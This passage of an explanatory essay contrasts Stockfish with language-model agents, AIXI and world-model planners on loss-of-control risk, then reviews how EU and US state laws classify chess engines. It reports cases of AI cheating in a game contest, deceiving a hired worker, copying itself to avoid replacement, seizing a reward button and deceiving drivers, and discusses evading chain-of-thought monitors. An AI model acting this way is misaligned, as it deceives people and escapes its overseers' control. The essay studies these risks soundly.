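In chess itself, an agent's world model is less reliable than Stockfish's. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) points out that ordinary chess programs represent the board and the rules explicitly, which largely guarantees a consistent picture of the position. A language model has to follow the pieces from text and can lose track of them.

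In LLM CHESS, each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random, a kind of opponent Shannon had beaten easily. All the models could ask for a list of legal moves, but reasoning models won only 45% of their games on average, and non-reasoning models won 0.7%. In 72% of the non-reasoning models' games, play ended because the model failed to follow instructions. OpenAI's o3 was the only model to win every game. On a low reasoning setting, it reached a rating of about 758 against a chess engine, slightly above the chess.com average.

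Models from 2026 are much stronger. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested several over 32 games each against a range of engines, and estimated ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These ratings are on a scale matched to Lichess, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730.

Other lists give lower ratings. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587, though it had played only 23 games. Pricope (2026), in *RetroChessBench*, cites a list from October 2026 that puts the newer GPT-6 Astra at 1531 or 1745, depending on how much reasoning it does. The lists use different methods, so their numbers aren't comparable, but all of them put these models far below grandmasters and even further below Stockfish. Skill at chess is a poor guide to loss-of-control risk, since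 researchers worry about language models rather than Stockfish, even though the models play worse.

Language models also attempt illegal moves, especially in strange positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave models three kinds of positions, 500 of each, and counted the illegal moves.

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
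|---|---|---|
| Common in games between strong players | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces on random squares | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a system that had fully learned them shouldn't break them more often in unfamiliar ones. Leela Chess Zero made no illegal moves, because its code filters them out.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. The models ran on their lowest reasoning settings, and GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when Pleiss and colleagues let it reason more. They also counted answers in an invalid format as errors, and these account for nearly half of Claude's errors.

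A list of legal moves also helps. In *ChessArena* (2025), a small language model with chess training attempted illegal moves 30.7% of the time without the list and 0.2% with it.

With more reasoning and positions from real games, models rarely attempt illegal moves, but the errors still matter over a whole game. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* reports that 98.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's moves and 99.5% of GPT-6.1 Sol's are legal. If we treat the errors as independent, a model with a 98.7% rate will attempt at least one illegal move in about 41% of 40-move games.

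An illegal chess move does no damage, because the program that runs the game rejects it. When a language-model agent uses a command line, the computer rejects commands that the agent's account lacks permission to run, but it carries out a permitted command even if that command would do serious damage.

### Reasoning that people can read

A language-model agent has an important safety advantage in that it reasons in words, so an overseer can read its reasoning and look for signs of trouble, sometimes before the agent acts. For example, Kelly (2026) writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the "thoughts" of Google's Gemini 3 models refer to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, which any keen chess player would understand.

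Nobody can read Stockfish's search like that. When it searches 500 million positions a second, a person who spent one second on each would need almost 16 years to review a single second of search. The engine prints its best line, but only as a short list of moves without reasons.

Written reasoning can also be too long for people to check. When pieces were placed on random squares, GPT-5 on a moderate reasoning setting used an average of nearly 17,000 tokens per move, which Pleiss and colleagues equate to about 51 pages. In practice, another AI system would have to do most of the reading.

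Someone who reads the text can see exactly where an argument fails. Pricope asked GPT-6 Astra to reconstruct games from their final positions. In one answer, Astra concluded that a game of 45 plies was impossible because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop. But the bishop can pass through g6 before the pawn gets there. Pricope notes that this shows a mistake in the argument but doesn't identify what inside the model caused it.

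Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately describes the computation behind the answer. They call it monitorable if an overseer can use it to detect what influenced the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures both. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

- **Faithfulness:** a second model sees the first model's answer to a question and predicts its answer to a slightly different one. If the reasoning is faithful, reading it should make the prediction more accurate.
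- **Monitorability:** researchers change something that alters the model's answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence from the reasoning alone. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a good result on either faithfulness or monitorability is not enough to establish the other. For example, a model might write that it plans to break a rule but give a false reason. Its reasoning would be unfaithful, but a monitor could still catch the plan. Training a model to reason more efficiently doesn't always make either measure worse.

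The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. A 2026 conference paper by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found that models' reasoning in ordinary use is "not always faithful". *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* is more encouraging. If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, those steps are more likely to reveal what it is doing.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. The text may help with the computation without describing it, or it may carry a hidden code. Outside researchers have tested 18 leading models for faithfulness, but as of November 2026 no leading developer had published a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests for its own models.

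A stronger chess system can explain its moves less well than a weaker one. Bhaskar and colleagues joined Leela's network to a small language model and trained the combination, called QUEEN, to explain its moves. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster. Its strength depended heavily on Leela's network, since early in training it was rated 1782 with the network and 514 without it. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded how well the explanations used chess concepts, QUEEN's scored 2.76 out of 5 and Sol's own scored 3.61, although Sol's chess rating is more than 600 points lower. Sol may have favoured its own style, but Gemini's explanations also scored higher than QUEEN's.

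### Incidents, and the sceptics' reply

OpenAI has had to deal with agents' poor judgement in practice. It built a new test for GPT-6 Astra based partly on what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. The test was meant to check whether users can rely on Astra's judgement when they give it a difficult task.

In October 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* relayed a report that Astra had apparently cheated in a contest between game-playing bots after it struggled to keep up. The headline calls the model frustrated, and sceptics object to this sort of language.

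Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* argues that scary AI stories read human drives into language models and often leave out what people told the models to do. In one popular story, GPT-4 couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, so it hired a person online and claimed to have poor eyesight. The transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire somebody, gave it an account and a false name, and prompted it when it went wrong.

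In another story, a chatbot copied itself to a new server to avoid replacement. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton took this as evidence that it didn't want to be shut down. The researchers who ran the test had instructed it to achieve its goal "at all cost", and an email in the test described how it might copy itself.

Hinton's reply to Quanta Magazine was essentially Omohundro's argument about instrumental subgoals. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered that people don't behave that way, since someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources. She thinks people suspect language models of wanting to survive because they communicate in words, and that nobody has the same worry about the video generator Sora. But Sora, like Stockfish, can produce only one kind of output, so language may not be the whole explanation.

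The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a system can care about surviving only if it has something like a body that would fall apart unless the system kept maintaining it. A language model's output doesn't affect whether the model continues to exist.

The sceptics' point about prompts is a good reason not to treat these tests as evidence of a survival instinct. But users also write careless instructions, and an agent that takes "at all cost" too literally can do harm even if it doesn't care about anything. Mitchell herself warns that letting these systems loose with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

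## What happens when the same kind of search is given a wider world

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an idealised agent called AIXI. Like a chess engine, it searches through possible actions and picks the one whose outcome scores best, but it does so for every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could carry out the full calculation, so AIXI serves as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) places Hutter's theory at the far end of a scale of machine intelligence, beyond human-level systems.

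### One pattern, two formulas

If we leave out the shortcuts, a chess engine playing White chooses its move by minimax:

$$m_1 = \arg\max_{m_1} \min_{m_2} \max_{m_3} \cdots f(P)$$

Here $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ are alternating moves, $P$ is the final position, and $f$ is the evaluation. "Arg max" means the option with the highest value.

AIXI works in steps. At step $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and it continues until the end of its life at step $n$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule in one line:

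$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{o_n r_n} [r_k + \cdots + r_n] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_n) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_n r_n} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be producing everything AIXI experiences, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. AIXI considers only programs that match its experience so far. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler explanations count for more. The square brackets hold the total future reward. The maxima represent AIXI's choices, and the sums average over what the environment might do in response.

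Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs fit its experience, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right, and action B earns 5 if the longer one is right. Each earns nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 8/9 for A and 5/9 for B, so AIXI picks A. If an earlier observation had ruled out the shorter program, it would pick B.

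In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter compares this alternation to minimax and shows that the two coincide when the agent already knows that it is playing a game like chess against a perfect opponent. The only possible reply at each turn is then the one that is worst for the agent, so there is nothing to average.

Hutter expects AIXI to learn chess from rewards alone if it can play many games. It would lose at first, often by attempting illegal moves. After learning which moves are legal, it would try to postpone defeat. It would then win a few games by luck and finally work out that minimax is best. Against a weak opponent, it would depart from minimax to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

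| | Stockfish | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Legal moves | Any signal its output channel can carry, such as commands to a motor |
| World model | The rules of chess | Every computable environment that fits its experience |
| What the score is about | A position on an internal board | A reward that arrives from outside |
| How far ahead it plans | The end of the game at most | The end of its life |

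The third row matters because it shows where each system's score comes from. Stockfish calculates its score from the pieces on its internal board, so nothing it could do in the room would raise the score. AIXI's reward comes from the world, so any action that increases the reward counts as success. Hutter notes that if the actions are movements of a robot arm, the agent could knock over the pieces, and he suggests treating illegal moves as losses. That would work as long as the referee noticed every illegal move, but an agent that could also influence the referee would have another way to win.

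Hutter also imagines AIXI controlling a humanoid robot, with a teacher who gives it rewards. He thinks researchers should study its possible behaviours before letting it loose, including manipulating or threatening the teacher. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky writes that Hutter came to accept, after discussions with Yudkowsky's colleagues, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button.

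Researchers have built working approximations of AIXI. The best-known one in 2012 combined a method from data compression with a tree search that had done well in computer Go. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Its learning method was much more general than Stockfish's, but it could only make moves in small games.

### A planner that is part of its own world

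AIXI considers every computable environment but, like Stockfish, leaves out the machine that does the planning. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents dualistic. Their example is Alexei, a video-game player who can hold the whole game in his head and doesn't have to think about himself. Stockfish is a limited version of Alexei. It has the complete rules and position but can't work out everything that follows from them. Its search includes its own future moves, but not the computer that will choose them.

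Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change. She differs from Alexei in four ways:

- No fixed channel separates her from her surroundings.
- She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete model of it.
- She can reason about herself and change herself.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything else, so other things can damage or alter her.

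A planner in the real world is in Emmy's position, and even the basic step of comparing options becomes difficult. Stockfish compares two moves by trying each on its internal board. Suppose Emmy can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and her model of the world is good enough to predict that she will take the five. The probability of taking the ten, $P(A)$, is then zero. If she tries to calculate the chance of a good result $B$ after taking it, she gets

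$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs about what it will get from each choice. It takes the $5 because it proves that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. That statement is true only because the program never takes the $10, and in logic an if-then statement with a false premise is always true.

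Wyeth and Hutter review several attempts to put AIXI inside its world. They are most positive about reflective AIXI, which can reason about machines as powerful as itself but still assumes unlimited computation. They also analyse a simpler version that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. In a world where the reward just copies the last action, an unlucky sequence of actions can stop this version from ever learning the pattern. A small correction to its probabilities lets it eventually learn any deterministic environment.

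A planner whose model leaves out the planner itself may be reckless instead of harmless if it has a wide enough choice of actions. This omission helps explain why Stockfish doesn't resist being switched off, but AIXI's model has it too. Yudkowsky warns that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head, because its model places it outside the world, and that it would also try to take control of its rewards.

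### Asking for the plan and not the action

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought there was an easier way to use a powerful planner safely. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both use data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows the user the action, its likely results and the alternatives.

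Karnofsky's main example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores several routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes the route can ask for another. Karnofsky also lists Rybka, a chess engine that was among the strongest of its day. He argues that a general AI system could work the same way and would be far safer than an agent. If such a system needed more data, it could recommend collecting some.

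Karnofsky's rough code sketch tries every possible action, predicts the outcome of each, and ends by reporting the action with the highest score. Stockfish similarly ends by printing `bestmove` and its chosen move. A website can display that move as advice or play it automatically in a game, so the same engine can be part of a tool or an agent without any change to its search.

Yudkowsky replied that the sketch left out all the hard parts. No program could try every action, so the answer would depend on the search method as well as the score. The report would also be hard to understand. Deep Blue's full explanation for a pawn move, for example, is a search tree with billions of lines. People might therefore want to score the system on how well they understand its reports, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on people. In a reader's example that Yudkowsky repeats, a patient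 asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is certain, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

A commenter on *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a book review, describes a similar difficulty with training. A developer may want a system that finds a good plan and prints it. If people rate the printed plans, training may instead produce a system that makes them think its plans are good, and the developer can't tell the two systems apart from the ratings alone.

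Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* raises a different problem, that the plan itself can be dangerous. A plan may meet a goal exactly as stated and be disastrous in every other respect. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering and returns two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Most readers would spot the flaw in the first plan but might miss one in the middle of a long technical proposal.

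Bostrom also worried about a search sophisticated enough to plan its own searching. Its plan might include getting more computing power, and it might act on that plan even though nobody built it as an agent. A participant in *superintelligence 16 tool ais*, an online reading group on the book, interpreted him as saying that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. Another participant objected that they could pause an ordinary problem-solving program and predict its next steps exactly, though not its final answer. They therefore felt sure that no agent would emerge from such a program, but were less confident about searches that use neural networks.

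The writer Gwern accepts that tools might be safer but doubts that people will stick to them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason to remove human approval is that it slows down every step. Suppose an engine takes one second to find a move and a person takes ten to approve it. Doubling the engine's speed would shorten the total only from 11 seconds to 10.5, but removing the person would shorten it to one. Fast trading firms such as Knight Capital could not have many people checking their orders and still trade quickly.

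"Advanced chess", in which people compete with help from engines, is a good example. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, people mostly chose from the engine's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

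The technical reason is that a system can learn and calculate better if it can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by only reporting. This part of the argument is less convincing for chess. Stockfish benefits greatly from choosing which lines to examine, but it makes all those choices within its own calculation. It became superhuman without running experiments or acting on anything outside itself.

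Stockfish satisfies some of the premises on each side of this debate:

| Premise | Who relies on it | Is it true of Stockfish? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating and acting are separate steps | Karnofsky | Yes, it prints a move and waits |
| The data stay fixed during the calculation | Karnofsky | Yes, the position and the network don't change |
| The user can follow the reasons for the answer | Karnofsky | Only partly, since it gives a line and a score |
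| The search could find a plan that harms people | Bostrom | No, it can find only chess moves |
| The search could make plans for getting more resources | Bostrom | No, it follows written rules for skipping and extending lines |
| Users gain by removing the person who checks | Gwern | Yes, people usually make its play worse |

Stockfish is safe because none of the plans it can find are harmful. The last row is evidence that its safety does not come from being a tool, since it often plays online with nobody checking its moves and is no more dangerous there than when it gives advice. The plans a general planner could find would include harmful ones, even if it only gave advice.

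### Planners with learned world models

Some researchers want to give search a much wider world. The best-known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed what he now calls objective-driven AI. In this design, a neural network learns a model of the world, mainly from video. To act, the system searches for a sequence of actions that it predicts will score well on its objectives, carries out the first part and plans again. Stockfish plays in much the same way, except that it also has to account for an opponent.

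Meta tested a simple version in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2, which controlled a robot arm. The user shows the system a picture of the desired result. If $\hat{s}_n$ is the model's prediction after $n$ actions and $s_{\text{goal}}$ is its internal description of the picture, the system looks for

$$\arg\min_{a_1, \ldots, a_n} \lVert \hat{s}_n(a_1, \ldots, a_n) - s_{\text{goal}} \rVert$$

It chooses the actions that should bring the scene closest to the picture. The arm could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had not seen in training, though not every time. LeCun then left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models.

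LeCun argues that such systems would be controllable because they can only act to minimise an objective function that people write. Designers can also add guardrails, which are extra penalties for dangerous behaviour. A kitchen robot could have a very high penalty for swinging its arm near people while it holds a knife. A language model has no such component, since its behaviour comes from training on text and examples.

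A system that calculates its costs internally from fixed rules has an advantage over AIXI, because it has no reward button to seize. But the costs depend on what its model predicts. If the model leaves out a child standing behind the counter, the system will assign a low cost to swinging the knife. Karnofsky warned that AI systems in general can cause disaster even with a safe, well-specified objective if their model of the world is wrong.

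A stronger search can make this worse. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 plans and its model wrongly gives the highest scores to ten harmful ones. Choosing at random would select a harmful plan once in a thousand attempts on average, but choosing the highest score would select one every time. Stockfish's evaluation has errors too, but its search corrects many of them by following the actual rules of chess. A robot's planner can search only with its learned model, so the model's errors may not show up until the robot acts.

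Language-model agents also make mistakes about the world, so the objection doesn't show that LeCun's approach is less safe than they are. Current robot planners work on short, simple tasks, so they provide little evidence about how well guardrails would work against a much stronger search.

### Chess as a closed world

Another explanation for Stockfish's harmlessness is that chess is a closed mathematical world. Instrumental subgoals such as winning material involve only the board because everything that could help the engine win is there.

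Stockfish is confined to chess because it can only choose chess moves, and its model and score cover only the board. The rules of a game alone don't confine the program that plays it, as with Yudkowsky's imaginary tic-tac-toe program. Hutter's robot arm could play the same chess as Stockfish and still knock over the pieces.

Driving is a useful test because it is only partly closed. It has rules, a limited set of controls and a clear destination, but it takes place among people. A route planner such as Google Maps is the mildest case because it only gives advice. But Gwern points out that drivers change the traffic by following that advice. The result can be Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down.

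Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes $x/100$ minutes when $x$ cars use it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. With 2,000 drivers on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. An app then finds a very short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads. This is the fastest option for each driver, so everybody takes it, and the trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take 85 minutes.

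The app has made 4,000 people late, but it didn't plan to, because it doesn't account for how its advice affects traffic. That could change if it learned from the effects of its own advice. A member of the reading group on Bostrom's book imagined a service that learns to route all drivers at once to reduce the average trip time, but leaves out trips that never finish. If nine trips take 30 minutes and one takes 90, the average is 36. If the slow driver crashes and drops out of the data, the average falls to 30. The service could learn to send slow drivers along dangerous roads without any concept of a crash.

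A self-driving car has more direct control. Its planner chooses how to steer, accelerate and brake over the next few seconds, and must predict how other drivers will react. If it predicts that they will give way when the car edges forward, edging forward becomes a useful subgoal. This is a way of influencing people, which Stockfish never does. But securing the car's fuel supply or stopping its owner from selling it would not be useful subgoals, because the planner can only steer, accelerate and brake, and its plans end within seconds.

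The closed-world argument is therefore still a good reason not to expect loss of control from a driving system of this kind, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will do no harm. Every move on Stockfish's list is harmless in any position. Engineers can't make the car safe just by checking its list of controls, because a turn of the wheel that is safe on an empty road can kill someone on a crowded one.

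The containment disappears if a general-purpose agent plans the journey and can also send messages and use other apps. If asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible, it could report a false accident on the motorway so that other drivers' apps send them elsewhere. The agent has the same destination and still chooses the plan with the earliest predicted arrival, but the plans available to it now include deceiving people.

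## How laws and risk frameworks classify game engines

Lawmakers sort AI systems mainly by whether they learned from data, how many kinds of task they can do and how much computing went into training them. These features are easier to check and write rules about than the plans a system might find. Today's Stockfish learned from data, but it can do only one task and needed relatively little computing to train.

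### Does Stockfish count as AI?

The European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of an "AI system". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (July 2025) give a chess program as an example of a system that falls outside this definition. The program runs "a minimax algorithm with heuristic evaluation functions" and can assess a position "without requiring prior learning from data".

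This was roughly true of Stockfish until August 2020, when its developers added NNUE, a learned evaluation network. Even the old evaluation formula was a borderline case, because the developers adjusted its numbers by playing test games. The current engine doesn't fit the example because its network learned from positions paired with target scores. That closely matches the Commission's description of supervised learning, one of the techniques that can make a program an AI system.

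The legal definition has seven parts:

| Part of the definition | Stockfish 19 |
|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes |
| Has some autonomy | Yes, nobody specifies the move it should find |
| May adapt after deployment | No lasting learning, but this part is optional |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes, it looks for the best score |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Probably, because of the learned network |
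| Produces outputs such as predictions or decisions | Yes, scores and moves |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Yes, through a board program or a robot arm |

Only the inference requirement is in serious doubt, and the guidelines are hard to follow on it. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make something an AI system, but exclude a chess program that works by searching. They also exclude some systems that use machine learning only to speed up an established method, for instance by supplying learned heuristics.

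Stockfish probably counts as an AI system, even if NNUE is seen as a learned heuristic inside an old search method. The guidelines exclude models that improve computational efficiency while maintaining performance. The first NNUE network did nearly the opposite, since it halved the number of positions Stockfish could search per second but made its choices much better. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

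The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, criticised an earlier version of the guidelines in ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It made three objections:

- The guidelines seem to exclude logistic regression, a simple statistical method, although the Act should cover it when it helps to make decisions about people.
- The Act treats the capacity to infer as something that goes beyond basic data processing, but the guidelines describe some methods that infer and still count as basic.
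- The guidelines treat long use as a sign that a method is basic, and ICCL thinks a method's age should be irrelevant.

The July version still contains the disputed passages. ICCL's point about age matters for chess because alpha-beta search is more than 60 years old and would look "basic" by that standard, however well an engine using it played.

Whether a system learns from data is a poor test of loss-of-control risk. The switch to NNUE probably brought Stockfish into the legal definition of AI without making it more dangerous. The test makes more sense for the Act's wider purpose of protecting people's rights, because a learned function can treat people unfairly in ways that nobody programmed.

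### Why it would face few duties

The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the EU AI Act. The exceptions are banned practices, high-risk systems, a few kinds of system with transparency duties, and general-purpose models, which have their own chapter.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. ICCL mentions deciding who is eligible for public benefits as one high-risk use. A simple statistical formula could therefore face strict requirements if a government used it this way, while a superhuman chess engine faces none. This is reasonable, because a mistake in the formula could leave somebody without money for food.

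The transparency rules are the most likely to affect a chess website. They cover some systems that interact directly with people, so a site might have to tell visitors when they are playing against a program.

### The test for general-purpose models

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because developers can't easily check their models against that description, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

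The Commission included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other type of output allows such a wide range of abilities. It chose $10^{23}$ operations as typical for a model with a billion weights and a large amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a network with $N$ weights on $D$ examples is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

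With a billion weights, $10^{23}$ operations would be enough for about 17 trillion words or pieces of words.

Stockfish's network is far below the threshold. If it has 75 million weights, roughly its size in 2025, and trains on 500 billion positions once each, the formula gives about $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or one 440th of the threshold. This is an overestimate, because most of the network's inputs are off in any one position. However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's method can also count the computing used to create training data, unless the data are public. This could raise the total considerably, since a much larger Leela network scored the positions.

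More training compute would not make a chess engine a general-purpose model. One of the European Commission's examples is a model trained specifically "for playing chess or video games" with $10^{24}$ operations, ten times the compute threshold. It isn't a general-purpose model because it can't generate language or turn text into images or video. If it is competent only at a narrow set of tasks, that confirms the classification.

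Another example is a model trained with the same amount of computing to transcribe speech. It passes both parts of the simple test, but the Commission would still exclude it if it could do nothing else well. The same reasoning would probably exclude a chess program that explains its moves in words, if it were good at nothing else. A model below the threshold can still count if it is unusually general. The Commission calls computing an "imperfect proxy" for generality and ability.

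The Act's duties on loss of control apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can add equally capable models. Developers of models in this group must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of the risks to assess.

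A chess engine can't be legally classified as having systemic risk, however much computing power its developers use, because that category covers only general-purpose models. Extra training made AlphaZero and Leela better only at chess, which supports limiting the category this way.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have laws that mention loss of control directly. The text of California's law appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

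- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Developers must also report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person.

All of this applies only to frontier models, which the law defines as foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad set of data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Stockfish meets no part of this definition, because its network learned only from chess positions and produces only a score, and programmers have adapted the engine to little besides chess variants.

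New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same three conditions and the same threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Their requirements differ more. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Only Illinois requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

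New York's law originally used a different test, with thresholds of $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes wording that covered "an artificial intelligence model", without requiring it to be general. If a company had spent enough on training a chess engine, the engine would have been a frontier model under the original law, but not under the version the governor signed in March 2026.

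The amendment improved the law in this respect, though nobody is likely to spend $100 million on training a chess engine.

Few models of any kind pass the American threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the current number at "only a handful" and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European threshold for general-purpose models is a thousand times lower, and it already covered at least 201 models in July 2025, according to an Epoch AI count reported in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

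### Superhuman but narrow

Researchers at Google DeepMind have put Stockfish in a risk framework by name. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate AI systems separately for performance and generality. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they discuss as AI that is at least as capable as people at most tasks.) Part of their table looks like this:

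| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: at least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | The ChatGPT of 2023 |
| Level 4: at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Level 5: better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet |

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. The table's right-hand column describes general systems as of 2023, and they have improved greatly since then, but Stockfish's place in the table hasn't changed.

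Morris and colleagues classify systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. The switch to NNUE therefore did not change Stockfish's category under their scheme, though it probably did under the EU definition. Their approach fits the evidence from AlphaZero and other learned game programs better than the EU's does.

"Levels of AGI" predicts that the risks from all narrow systems will come mostly from human actions, such as misuse. Cheating at chess tournaments is an example. The paper expects many of the extreme risks to emerge only at the top two levels of general AI, where a system might deceive its operators to achieve a badly specified goal. It also rates autonomy separately from ability, and warns that a system's interface, task and users affect its risk. It lists a chess engine that helps somebody train as an example of AI as a "collaborator", well short of a fully autonomous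 agent.

Some proposals to stop the development of superintelligence would also still allow narrow systems. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for stopping the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. It mainly opposes AI that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence. It acknowledges that narrow agents can already "trounce all people" at Go, chess and poker, but these agents lack the generality that this combination requires.

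*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would restrict AI training mainly by the amount of computing used. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Smaller runs would need neither. By the rough estimate above, training Stockfish's network would be permitted because the run is small, whether or not the network is narrow. A chess network trained with $10^{25}$ operations would be banned unless the coalition made an exception.

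This is a drawback of classifying systems by computing power alone, but Scher and colleagues have a reason to accept some drawbacks like it. Countries that don't trust each other can count chips and inspect data centres much more easily than they can agree on whether a secret model is general.

### What a generality test could miss

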